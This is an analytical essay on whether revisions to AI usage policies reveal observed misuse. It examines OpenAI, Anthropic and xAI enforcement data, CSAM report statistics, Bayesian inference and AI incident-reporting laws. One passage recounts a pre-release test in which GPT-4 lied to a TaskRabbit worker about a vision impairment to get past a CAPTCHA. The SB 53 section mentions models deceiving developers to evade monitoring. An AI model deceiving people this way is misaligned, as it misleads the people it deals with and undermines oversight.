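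OpenAI changed its approach to the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a news story reposted online, quotes O'Leary, one of the company's representatives in talks with Canadian ministers, as saying that OpenAI would report the same account to the police if it found it now. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

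OpenAI reported users to the police more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 October, it announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and could automatically end a chat if someone seemed fixated on violence. Teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons, even in answer to questions that looked harmless. OpenAI had logged its new usage policy nine days earlier, and it included none of these limits in that policy.

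This makes sense because a usage policy tells users what they may not do. The contested decision in this case was OpenAI's own, about how dangerous an account must look before staff call the police, and a list of prohibited uses has no obvious place for that. Even a perfect archive of OpenAI's usage policies would not show that the company had changed its mind.

### How misuse stays out of the text

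Known misuse most often leaves no mark because a broad rule already covers it. At the end of both scam cases in its February report, OpenAI writes that its policies "strictly prohibit" fraud and scams. It could ban the fake dating agency under that rule without having anticipated that kind of scheme. Companies also have some reason to keep their rules broad, since people may look for schemes missing from a long, specific list. Companies with broad rules will leave the thinnest record of misuse in their revision histories, however much they catch.

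Companies can also respond through detection and the model's behaviour. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI then banned the account, so a new rule wasn't needed. The refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign, though. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

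OpenAI learned this only because the user returned. Companies often don't find out about misuse, and they can hardly write rules in response to misuse they haven't noticed. When the Privacy Commissioner asked for numbers, X reported that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. But xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for the separate Grok app, where images are private unless the user shares a link. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* recounts that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised fakes of real women by searching through public Grok links. The companies removed them after the magazine asked about them.

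A company may also know about misuse and keep quiet. OpenAI had known about the Tumbler Ridge account for eight months before the shooting made the ban public. Silence can be reasonable, because publishing every worrying conversation would violate users' privacy, and most of those users presumably never hurt anyone. But outsiders can't tell a quietly banned account from one that never existed. Companies now have some legal duties to report incidents, but those reports don't necessarily reach the public.

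Once people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer usually can't observe what they do with it. xAI released an older model, Grok 2, in this form. Under the licence, commercial users must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, but xAI has no monitoring system on their servers, so it would have to hear about misuse from a victim, a journalist or a researcher. A change to the rules for such a model is therefore very weak evidence that the developer observed misuse, and a lack of changes is no evidence of good behaviour.

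Some of the most organised offenders prefer models they can run locally. In its June report, OpenAI noted that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models, and it couldn't explain why the two groups it had caught were using American ones. Only a small part of this activity may reach ChatGPT, and only that part could influence OpenAI's rules.

### How many of the cases changed the text

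The table covers the ten operations from OpenAI's three reports, plus the Grok images and the Tumbler Ridge account. A case counts as producing a textual change if the company later added or reworded a public rule on the same conduct.

| Case | Date of misuse | Became public | Rule before | Rule after | What changed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scams and covert operations (OpenAI) | By February 2026 | 25 February 2026 | Ban on deceit, fraud and impersonation | Same | Account bans |
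| Two Chinese influence campaigns (OpenAI) | By June 2026 | June 2026 | Ban on deceit and impersonation | Same | Account bans |
| Russian "Burke Institute" campaign (OpenAI) | By August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | Ban on deceit and impersonation | Same | Account bans |
| Sexualised images (xAI) | From late December 2025 | Late December 2025 | Ban on pornographic likenesses and sexualising children | Explicit ban on undressing real people, by 12 July 2026 | Filters, paid access, internal guidelines |
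| Tumbler Ridge account (OpenAI) | By June 2025 | 21 February 2026 | A rule that the account had already broken | No announced change on violence | More readiness to refer users to police, limits on detail about attacks |

One of the twelve cases led to a change in the policy text. If OpenAI's ten operations count as a single case, the share is one in three. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often misuse changes the rules, because the cases are not a random sample. The Grok images and the Tumbler Ridge account were included because they were notorious and well documented, and notorious cases put more pressure on a company to make a public change.

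OpenAI's ten operations are biased in the opposite direction. The company chose which ones to publish, and it bans accounts for breaking its rules, so its threat reports will mostly contain misuse that a rule already covered. Misuse that exposed a gap in the rules is less likely to appear there. The choice of company also matters. Anthropic connected new rules to three of the seven areas of misuse in its September 2026 threat report, so a table built from that report would have made policy changes look like a fairly common response.

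## What do system cards and transparency reports add?

A company usually publishes a system card with each major model and a transparency report every six months, so both come out more predictably than new versions of its usage policy. But a system card mostly describes tests the company ran before release. A transparency report includes counts of misuse after release, though these can rise or fall several-fold without any change in how people behave.

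### Tests before release

Anthropic (2026) says its system cards cover a model's capabilities, its known limitations and risks, its training, and the results of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include misuse by customers.

Some of the testing is based on the usage policy. Anthropic's red teams try to use the model for things the policy forbids, such as fraud and inciting violence, and its staff test particular policy topics with outside experts. If a card reports a test for fraud, the company was thinking about fraud by the time it published the card. This is evidence only that the company anticipated the misuse, because the testers wrote the harmful requests themselves. If the model helps them plan a scam, it has a weakness, but the test doesn't show whether any customer has found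 it.

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test that could be mistaken for a case of misuse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined the model before release, gave it a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. A real person was deceived, but researchers had set up the task, so it shouldn't be counted as fraud by one of OpenAI's users.

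*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the 13 companies it scored tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but that the use and impact of models after release were among the topics they disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models scored. The index also drew on information outside system cards, so companies weren't just publishing their usage data elsewhere.

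A card published on launch day can describe only misuse of earlier models, since the public hasn't used the new one yet. If it mentions a scam that customers attempted, the card's date is only the latest possible date for that scam. Limited releases are a partial exception. Anthropic let its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work, and a company could report what it learned from such a trial in a later card. But organisations chosen for security work are unlikely to misuse a model in the ways the public would.

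Companies could get around this by updating the card after release, but there is little sign that they do. ConductAtlas detected a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 10 September 2026 and rated it low severity because OpenAI had only reformatted the title. The edit shows that a published card can change, so researchers should save copies of cards, as they do with policies.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a better place to look for evidence of misuse after a model's launch. The company publishes them every three to six months, without waiting for a new model, so they could include misuse it has seen since the last launch. The reports, which outside parties review, cover threat models, the safeguards in use and the overall level of risk. But they are about whether Anthropic should continue developing and deploying its models, so ordinary fraud may get little space.

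### Anthropic's ban counts

Anthropic also publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. The oldest figures in the table come from a page last updated in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the newest come from a page updated in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

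| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

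The number of bans fell by 37 percent between the first two periods and rose almost eightfold between the last two. The policy text explains neither change. Anthropic's June 2024 rules were in force throughout the first two periods, so no revision caused the fall. The September 2025 version took effect partway through the third period, but it mostly merged or narrowed existing rules, so it could hardly have caused such a large rise.

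It is also unclear what the banned users did. In its report on the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described enforcement against users who violated its usage policy. From the next report on, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which covers where people may use its products. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by rule. The wording stayed the same for the last two periods, so it can't by itself explain the eightfold rise. One spammer with many accounts could also add hundreds or thousands of bans to the total.

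The appeals suggest that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026. Users appealed about 3.5 percent of bans in each of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3 to 10.6 percent. Anthropic may have begun banning people on weaker evidence, or it may have begun reviewing bans more leniently. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. There were probably many more wrongful bans than overturned ones, because some people who lose an account unfairly open another or use a different chatbot instead of appealing.

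OpenAI publishes less on this. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly counts of government data requests and child safety reports, but no totals for bans or appeals. Both companies also publish transparency reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, so its figures shouldn't be combined with the half-yearly counts.

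### Reports of child sexual abuse material

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. American companies must report such cases when they become aware of them. As a result, these reports are the longest enforcement series that OpenAI and Anthropic have in common, but the two companies count different things.

OpenAI gives separate totals for reports and for pieces of content, such as images or videos. The figures for 2024 appear in a WIRED story from December 2025, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

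| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.43 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

Neither column counts offenders or distinct images. OpenAI says in its notes on the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or content, and that the total includes supplemental reports on especially serious cases. If the same image turns up in two accounts, OpenAI can count it twice. Across the industry, only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

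OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so a report may be about something a person typed. Anthropic's counts come mainly from uploads. Claude's output is text, including text read aloud, so a higher count doesn't mean Claude generated abuse images.

In mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a list of known abuse material. By the next report it had added classifiers, software that can recognise material not yet on any list. It then switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. A report can contain several pieces, so the change from 5,005 to 15,079 doesn't show a threefold rise in either pieces or reports.

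In the first half of 2026, hash matching against known material produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, about 84 percent, while the classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar cases. (The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of Anthropic's total.) Unless the mix was very different in 2025, most of the earlier jump from 613 to 5,005 pieces of content came from known material rather than new material found by classifiers. More people may have uploaded known material, or Anthropic may have scanned more files.

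### What a rise in reports can mean

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. To see how much of this could be due to more misuse, it helps to write the total as a product:

reports = users × uploads per user × abusive share of uploads × share detected × reports per piece of content

This leaves out text requests but is good enough to show the problem. Only the third factor measures how often people misuse the service, and OpenAI publishes the result without most of the other factors.

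The last factor is easy to calculate. The number of pieces of content rose 23-fold, much less than the number of reports, because OpenAI went from 3.43 pieces per report to about one. At the 2024 ratio, the content from 2025 would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each image, or more of its reports may have been about text requests with no image. Either way, a factor of about 3.5 in the headline figure doesn't reflect how many abuse images OpenAI found.

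User growth explains another part. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. Those dates don't match the reporting periods exactly, but if users grew fourfold and nothing else changed, the amount of content would have grown fourfold too. Changes in uploads, misuse and detection would then have to account for the remaining factor of about 5.7, and the table shows four ways they could.

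| Explanation | Uploads per user | Abusive share of uploads | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New upload features | 5.7 times higher | Same | Same |
| Better detection | Same | Same | 5.7 times higher, such as from 10 to 57 percent |
| More misuse | Same | 5.7 times higher | Same |
| More uploads, better detection and less misuse | 3 times higher | Half as high | 3.8 times higher |

The last row is the most serious problem for using these counts as a record of misuse. OpenAI's reports could have risen 79-fold even if the typical upload had become half as likely to be abusive.

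OpenAI told WIRED that in late 2024 it had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports, that more of its products had begun to accept image uploads, and that its products had become more popular. These reasons are plausible and could account for the whole rise, though a company would rather give them than say that its users had become more abusive. They may also explain some of the further 69 percent increase by the first half of 2026. OpenAI released its video app Sora in September 2025, between the two periods.

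A few more figures would help separate the explanations. The number of uploads in each period would settle the first column of the table. Counts of distinct accounts and distinct files would show whether a few people or a few widely shared images caused the rise. A company could also publish a breakdown by detection method every time, as Anthropic did in 2026, and say when it introduced new tools. It could also run its old detector on the new period's uploads and report how many that detector would have caught.

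The most direct way to estimate the abusive share would be to check a random sample of uploads from each period, using the same method. Anthropic did something similar for election misuse when it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. But measuring rare abuse requires a much larger sample. If one upload in a million were abusive, a sample of 250,000 would contain no abusive uploads about 78 percent of the time.

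Without such figures, the next change in detection will be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI announced a new detection tool on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. If the tool works well, reports from the companies that use it should go up even if their users' behavior doesn't change.

### Amazon's 380,000 reports

The worst misreading of these counts so far mistook reports of known abuse material for reports of AI-generated images. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that, as Bloomberg discovered six months later, Amazon had found matches with known abuse material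 while scanning data for training its AI models. Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated images.

The confusion arose because companies that report to the CyberTipline tick the same "Generative AI" box for quite different things, including images a model has made, text prompts asking for such images, and old material in training data. Amazon had also set its matching threshold low so as not to miss anything, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Many of its reports may therefore not have involved abuse material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't even include the file in question.

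*The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC's later breakdown for the whole of 2025, counts more than 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, including 1.1 million from Amazon. The largest of the remaining groups, more than 145,000 reports, concerned people using AI tools to alter abuse material. More than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate such material from uploaded images and text prompts, and over 7,000 concerned people who generated or possessed AI-made material. These three groups come to about 182,000 reports, or 12 percent of the total. Another 133,000 had too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

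Some AI companies also file reports that police can do little with. NCMEC lists companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked enough information to locate the offence. The list includes xAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC said that xAI and Amazon had improved considerably in early 2026.

New laws can raise the numbers too. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report child sex trafficking in the same way as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and thinks the new figure is closer to the truth. If so, the old count mostly reflected how little companies were reporting.

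### Disclosure of enforcement

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5. These drops somewhat overstate the decline because the researchers changed many of the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several became harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

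The index suggests that companies are more willing to explain how they enforce their rules than to disclose what users do. In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified how their usage policies worked and how they enforced them after the researchers asked each company for a report. In 2025, American companies scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Data on actual use remained scarce, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the weakest topics. They also found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more, which is consistent with the difference in their ban counts.

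OpenAI has promised to publish more about violence in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't said which numbers the report will contain. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing how many accounts it bans, how many referrals it makes to the police in each country, or how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically.

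OpenAI has already reported more than 200 police referrals in three months, but this figure has the same weaknesses as the other counts. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It had also loosened its criteria since deciding in 2025 not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Under the policy it described in April 2026, a user no longer has to spell out a target, means and timing to be referred, and this change alone could have increased referrals. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a man in Brazil who denies the accusations and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

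The planned report could still be more useful than any of these totals. OpenAI says it will include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears on its service, along with new safeguards and policy changes. If the company says which examples led to which changes, readers won't have to infer the connection from the wording of a rule. The period covered by the first edition will include 21 October 2026, the date of OpenAI's latest policy revision.

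## How reliable is the inference, and how closely can it date misuse?

Inferring misuse from rule changes can go wrong in two ways. A company may add a rule without having seen any misuse, as OpenAI probably did with the clauses that match European law. It may also see misuse and add no rule, as OpenAI did after catching ten operations between its last two revisions. The value of a new rule as evidence of misuse depends on how often each happens.

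A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a company had observed a particular kind of misuse on its own service before it published its latest policy. The evidence is a new rule against that misuse. If the ratio is 1, the company was equally likely to add the rule whether or not it had observed the misuse, so the rule is not evidence that it had.

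### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has caught people forging medical certificates with its model. Suppose also that companies add a rule 30 percent of the time when they have seen such misuse and 15 percent of the time when they haven't. The calculation is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the rule if the company saw misuse ÷ chance of the rule if it didn't)

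The ratio is 30 ÷ 15, or 2. Even odds become two to one, which is a probability of about 67 percent.

If the new policy has no such rule, the ratio is 70 ÷ 85, or about 0.82, and the probability falls only to about 45 percent. The missing rule is weak evidence because companies in this example usually add no rule even when they have seen the misuse.

The table repeats the calculation for a rule copied from a new statute and for a rule that the company itself links to one of its threat reports. The percentages are again invented.

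| Evidence | Chance if the company saw misuse | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, unexplained | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% |
| No new rule | 70% | 85% | 0.82 | 45% |
| New rule copied from a statute | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| New rule that the company ties to its own report | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 98% |

A company facing a new law will usually add the rule whatever its users have done, so the copied rule provides almost no evidence of misuse. A company seldom ties a rule to a report even when it could, but it would hardly ever do so if the misuse hadn't happened. The 0.2 percent allows for mistakes and misleading announcements.

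The 98 percent is the probability that the misuse happened, not that it caused the rule. Nearly all of that probability also comes from trusting the company's account, so a reader who has the threat report would believe the misuse happened without seeing the policy.

Nobody knows the real percentages. Of the twelve known cases of misuse examined earlier, one led to a new rule, or one in three if OpenAI's ten operations count as a single case. Using one in three instead of 30 percent, and keeping the invented 15 percent for a rule without misuse, gives a 69 percent chance of misuse given a new rule. Using one in twelve gives 36 percent, so a new rule would be evidence *against* misuse. This could happen if companies mostly catch people under existing rules and write new ones for things they haven't yet seen. The cases are too biased a sample to settle whether a new rule is evidence for or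 against misuse. The chance of a rule without misuse is even harder to estimate, because that would require a list of things companies looked for and never found.

### Starting probabilities and repeated evidence

The starting probability often matters more than the rule. A service with hundreds of millions of users has almost certainly seen spam, so a reader might start at 99 percent, and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that only to 99.5 percent. A reader might start at 2 percent for an attempt to design a radiological weapon, and the same ratio raises that to about 4 percent. The attempt is still improbable, even though the rule against it is much more alarming to read.

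Readers can also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. Five clauses in OpenAI's policy closely match Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and all five concern some form of profiling or biometric identification. Because the Act explains all five, even together they add hardly any evidence that OpenAI had caught customers profiling people. A reader who treated them as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would get a combined ratio of 32 and wrongly raise the probability from 50 to 97 percent.

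A policy's revision history does not measure how often people misuse the service. Anthropic has a section of rules against undermining democratic processes, but requests that broke its election rules were rare in the sample of conversations it analysed before the 2026 midterms. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations, and requests that broke the rules were about a fifth as common.

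### What makes a rule better or worse evidence

Anthropic writes in its *Voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates its policy "to reflect new insights into how our models are being used". This makes the inference more plausible overall, but it applies equally to every clause, so a reader needs evidence specific to a clause to decide whether that clause came from misuse.

| Feature | Effect on the inference | Reason |
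|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording | Strengthens | A company is less likely to think of a very specific act without a case |
| Revision outside the usual cycle | Strengthens | Something made the company hurry |
| Stated reason for that particular rule | Strengthens | A company has little reason to invent misuse of its own product |
| Outside corroboration | Strengthens | The reader no longer depends on the company alone |
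| Close match with a law | Weakens | The company would have added the rule anyway |
| New product launched at the same time | Weakens | The company needed rules for it before anyone had used it |
| Older rule against the same conduct | Weakens | The new text may only reorganise or clarify |
| Broad or standard wording | Weakens | Any lawyer could have written it |
| Revision on a fixed schedule | Weakens | The date would have been the same without misuse |

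In the worked example, narrow wording would lower the 15 percent chance that a company would write the rule without having seen misuse. If that chance were only 5 percent, the ratio would be 6 and the probability that the company had seen misuse would be about 86 percent. If the rule were so general that the chance rose to 25 percent, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability about 55 percent.

Anthropic's current rule against unauthorised resale is narrowly worded. It names services that pass other people's requests through an ordinary consumer subscription, and services that disguise which product or client is making the request. A lawyer imagining possible abuses would probably have written only "unauthorised resale". Because routing requests through consumer subscriptions is a specific practice that no obvious statute describes, Anthropic had very likely come across someone doing it.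 Narrow wording is much weaker evidence of observed misuse when someone else wrote it first, as European legislators did with emotion inference in workplaces and schools.

An unscheduled revision is good evidence of misuse only if its content also points to it. The only revision on Rijo's list that clearly falls outside Anthropic's yearly cycle is the quick one of late June 2024, and there is no sign that misuse prompted it.

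The strongest corroboration comes from independent investigations, such as the one by Canada's Privacy Commissioner into Grok. News coverage may only repeat the company's account. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned every account tied to the surveillance operations it uncovered, but the source for this claim is Anthropic. Counts of blocked outputs wouldn't be good corroboration either, since Anthropic warns that encountering one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation".

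### How closely a rule can date misuse

When a company links a rule to misuse, the misuse must have happened before the company published that statement. Anthropic's announcement of 8 October 2026 therefore gives a latest possible date for the influence operations, weapons work and surveillance it mentions, but no earliest date. Anthropic writes that it observed these patterns "in the past year", but the people responsible could have started well before its staff noticed them.

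Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) narrows the window to the months it covers, but it dates only the end of each operation on Claude, not the beginning. A reader with only the policy could not have narrowed the dates this far.

An unexplained rule shows only when the company was concerned about a misuse, not when the misuse began. Anthropic banned tracking people without their consent in September 2023. Three years later Klein, speaking for the company, told Axios that authoritarian states were using AI for surveillance and repression and that "It's no longer hypothetical." Klein's wording suggests that the company once considered this risk hypothetical. Anyone who took the 2023 rule as a sign that governments were already spying with Claude could have dated the misuse up to three years too early.

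Yearly revision makes the dates even less precise. Anthropic published its last two versions on 15 August 2025 and 8 October 2026, 419 days apart. If it added an unexplained rule to the later version because of a case it discovered between those dates, a reader who guessed the midpoint could be wrong by about seven months in either direction. Anthropic may also have discovered the case before August 2025, but too late to include it in that year's text. OpenAI's last two versions are at least 383 days apart, counting from the copy saved on 3 October 2025.

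Rules are no better as evidence of when misuse ended. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen people switch to open-source models once its safeguards or enforcement hindered them. In Mali, the government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models, so the surveillance could continue after the misuse of Claude had stopped.

### How historians read old prohibitions

Historians have argued for decades about whether a rule against something shows that people did it. One of their main examples is the penitential, a handbook medieval priests used to assign penances for sins. Some penitentials describe sins in startling detail. Going Medieval's *On Dildos and Penance* (2019) calls them a "super tricky source" because a strange sexual sin might have been common in the parish, or a celibate priest might have imagined it.

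Payer (1984), in *Sex and the Penitentials*, reads the penitentials as evidence of behaviour, arguing that their treatment of sexual sins became more sophisticated over the centuries in reaction to what people did. The publisher's description on 49th Shelf, a book site, presents this as a challenge to a "modern orthodoxy" that attributed the lists of sins to the fantasies of monks or the tidy categories of lawyers.

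The main argument against inferring misuse from a ban is that bans can be copied. Kahlos (2021), in *Bishops and People*, describes early medieval catalogues of forbidden practices that seem to repeat older lists almost word for word. A bishop who copied a ban on some pagan ritual may never have met anyone who performed it. Kahlos cites the historian Bernadette Filotas, who accepts that such sources show "what the clerics thought existed, not necessarily what did exist". But Filotas thinks even customary formulas may have roughly matched real behaviour.

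Growing detail can also come from editing, which is a problem for Payer's argument. Meens, in *The Practice and Literature of Penance*, gives perjury as an example. One group of books required seven years of penance, another required four, and a third tradition had several inconsistent rulings. In the eighth century, a compiler tried to clear up the confusion with a scale running from three years for a layperson to twelve for a bishop, and added separate penances for greed, need and mortal danger. The new text was much more detailed than most of its sources, but that is no reason to think more people were lying under oath. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it collected its scattered rules on deception into one section.

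Historians can partly correct for copying by looking for places where a text departs from its sources. The Cordoba penitential, one of three written in Spain between the late ninth and mid-eleventh centuries, draws on Frankish models, but Meens notes that it also contains rules apparently devised for Christians living among Muslims. A compiler in northern France would have had little reason to write those rules, so they probably reflect local circumstances. For the same reason, a new, narrowly worded line in a usage policy is better evidence of misuse than one found in every policy.

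Even a very specific rule can be ambiguous evidence that a real case prompted it. Theodore, a seventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, discussed whether someone who swallowed blood from bleeding gums needed to do penance. A worried parishioner may have asked him, or he may equally have been working out the consequences of a rule against consuming blood.

The best evidence comes from writers who recorded what they had seen or heard. Maximus, a bishop of Turin who died around 420, was puzzled when local people made a great noise during an eclipse of the moon. According to Kahlos, they explained that they were helping the moon. About a century later, Caesarius of Arles preached against the same custom, with its trumpets and bells, and Kahlos thinks it clear that members of his congregation practised it. Maximus's sermon is closer to a threat report than to a usage policy, because he describes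 what people did and how he learned of it. But he wanted the custom to stop, so his account of what it meant to the people who practised it needs more caution than his report that it happened.

Historians of penance cannot check most of these rules against behaviour, because few people wrote down what ordinary parishioners did. AI companies, by contrast, have records of the accounts they banned and the conversations they reviewed, at least for a time, and could often say whether a particular rule followed a particular case.

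## What incident disclosure is required today, and who can read it?

None of the new AI incident laws requires a company to tell the public when it catches a government running propaganda through its chatbot. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union wrote these laws mainly for grave harm and for models that escape control, and the reports go to officials. The table gives the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

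| Duty | Status | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour cases | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
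| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Companies need not publish their reports |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Companies need not publish their reports |
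| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025 | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Companies need not publish their reports |
| White House task force order | Announced on 9 October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models", without a definition | "Immediately" | Federal government | Not settled |

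### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
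- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Ordinary misuse could qualify only under the second item, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all of it. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control.

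A fraud would therefore count if a model ran it more or less alone and took more than a billion dollars. The fake dating agency that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 was run by people and took far less. The millions of sexualised images that people made with Grok don't fit any of the four items.

Even if the law had already been in force, the 24-hour deadline wouldn't have applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI banned months before its user killed eight people. The deadline covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and one user's worrying conversations don't.

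Outsiders will learn little from the reports companies file. The legislature exempted these reports from California's public records law on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers could learn from it that something serious had happened, but probably not at which company.

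A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the bill sets no penalty for them.

SB 53 gives the public more information about policies than about incidents. Whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish any general restrictions on the model's use. A large developer must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk, and within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. No similar rule applies to usage policies, so a developer can change them without giving a reason.

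### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, contrasts the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't expand the kinds of incident that must be reported.

Reports require as little information as they do in California. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the form will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's own.

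An earlier version, the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, would also have excluded ordinary fraud. The National Law Review lists "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among that version's reportable incidents, which could describe every scam that breaks a usage policy. But an event on the list counted only if it was evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

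Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments aligned the bill with California's law. The department has broad power to write detailed rules, so it could still ask for fuller reports, though it seems unlikely to use that power to collect cases of spam.

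### The European Union

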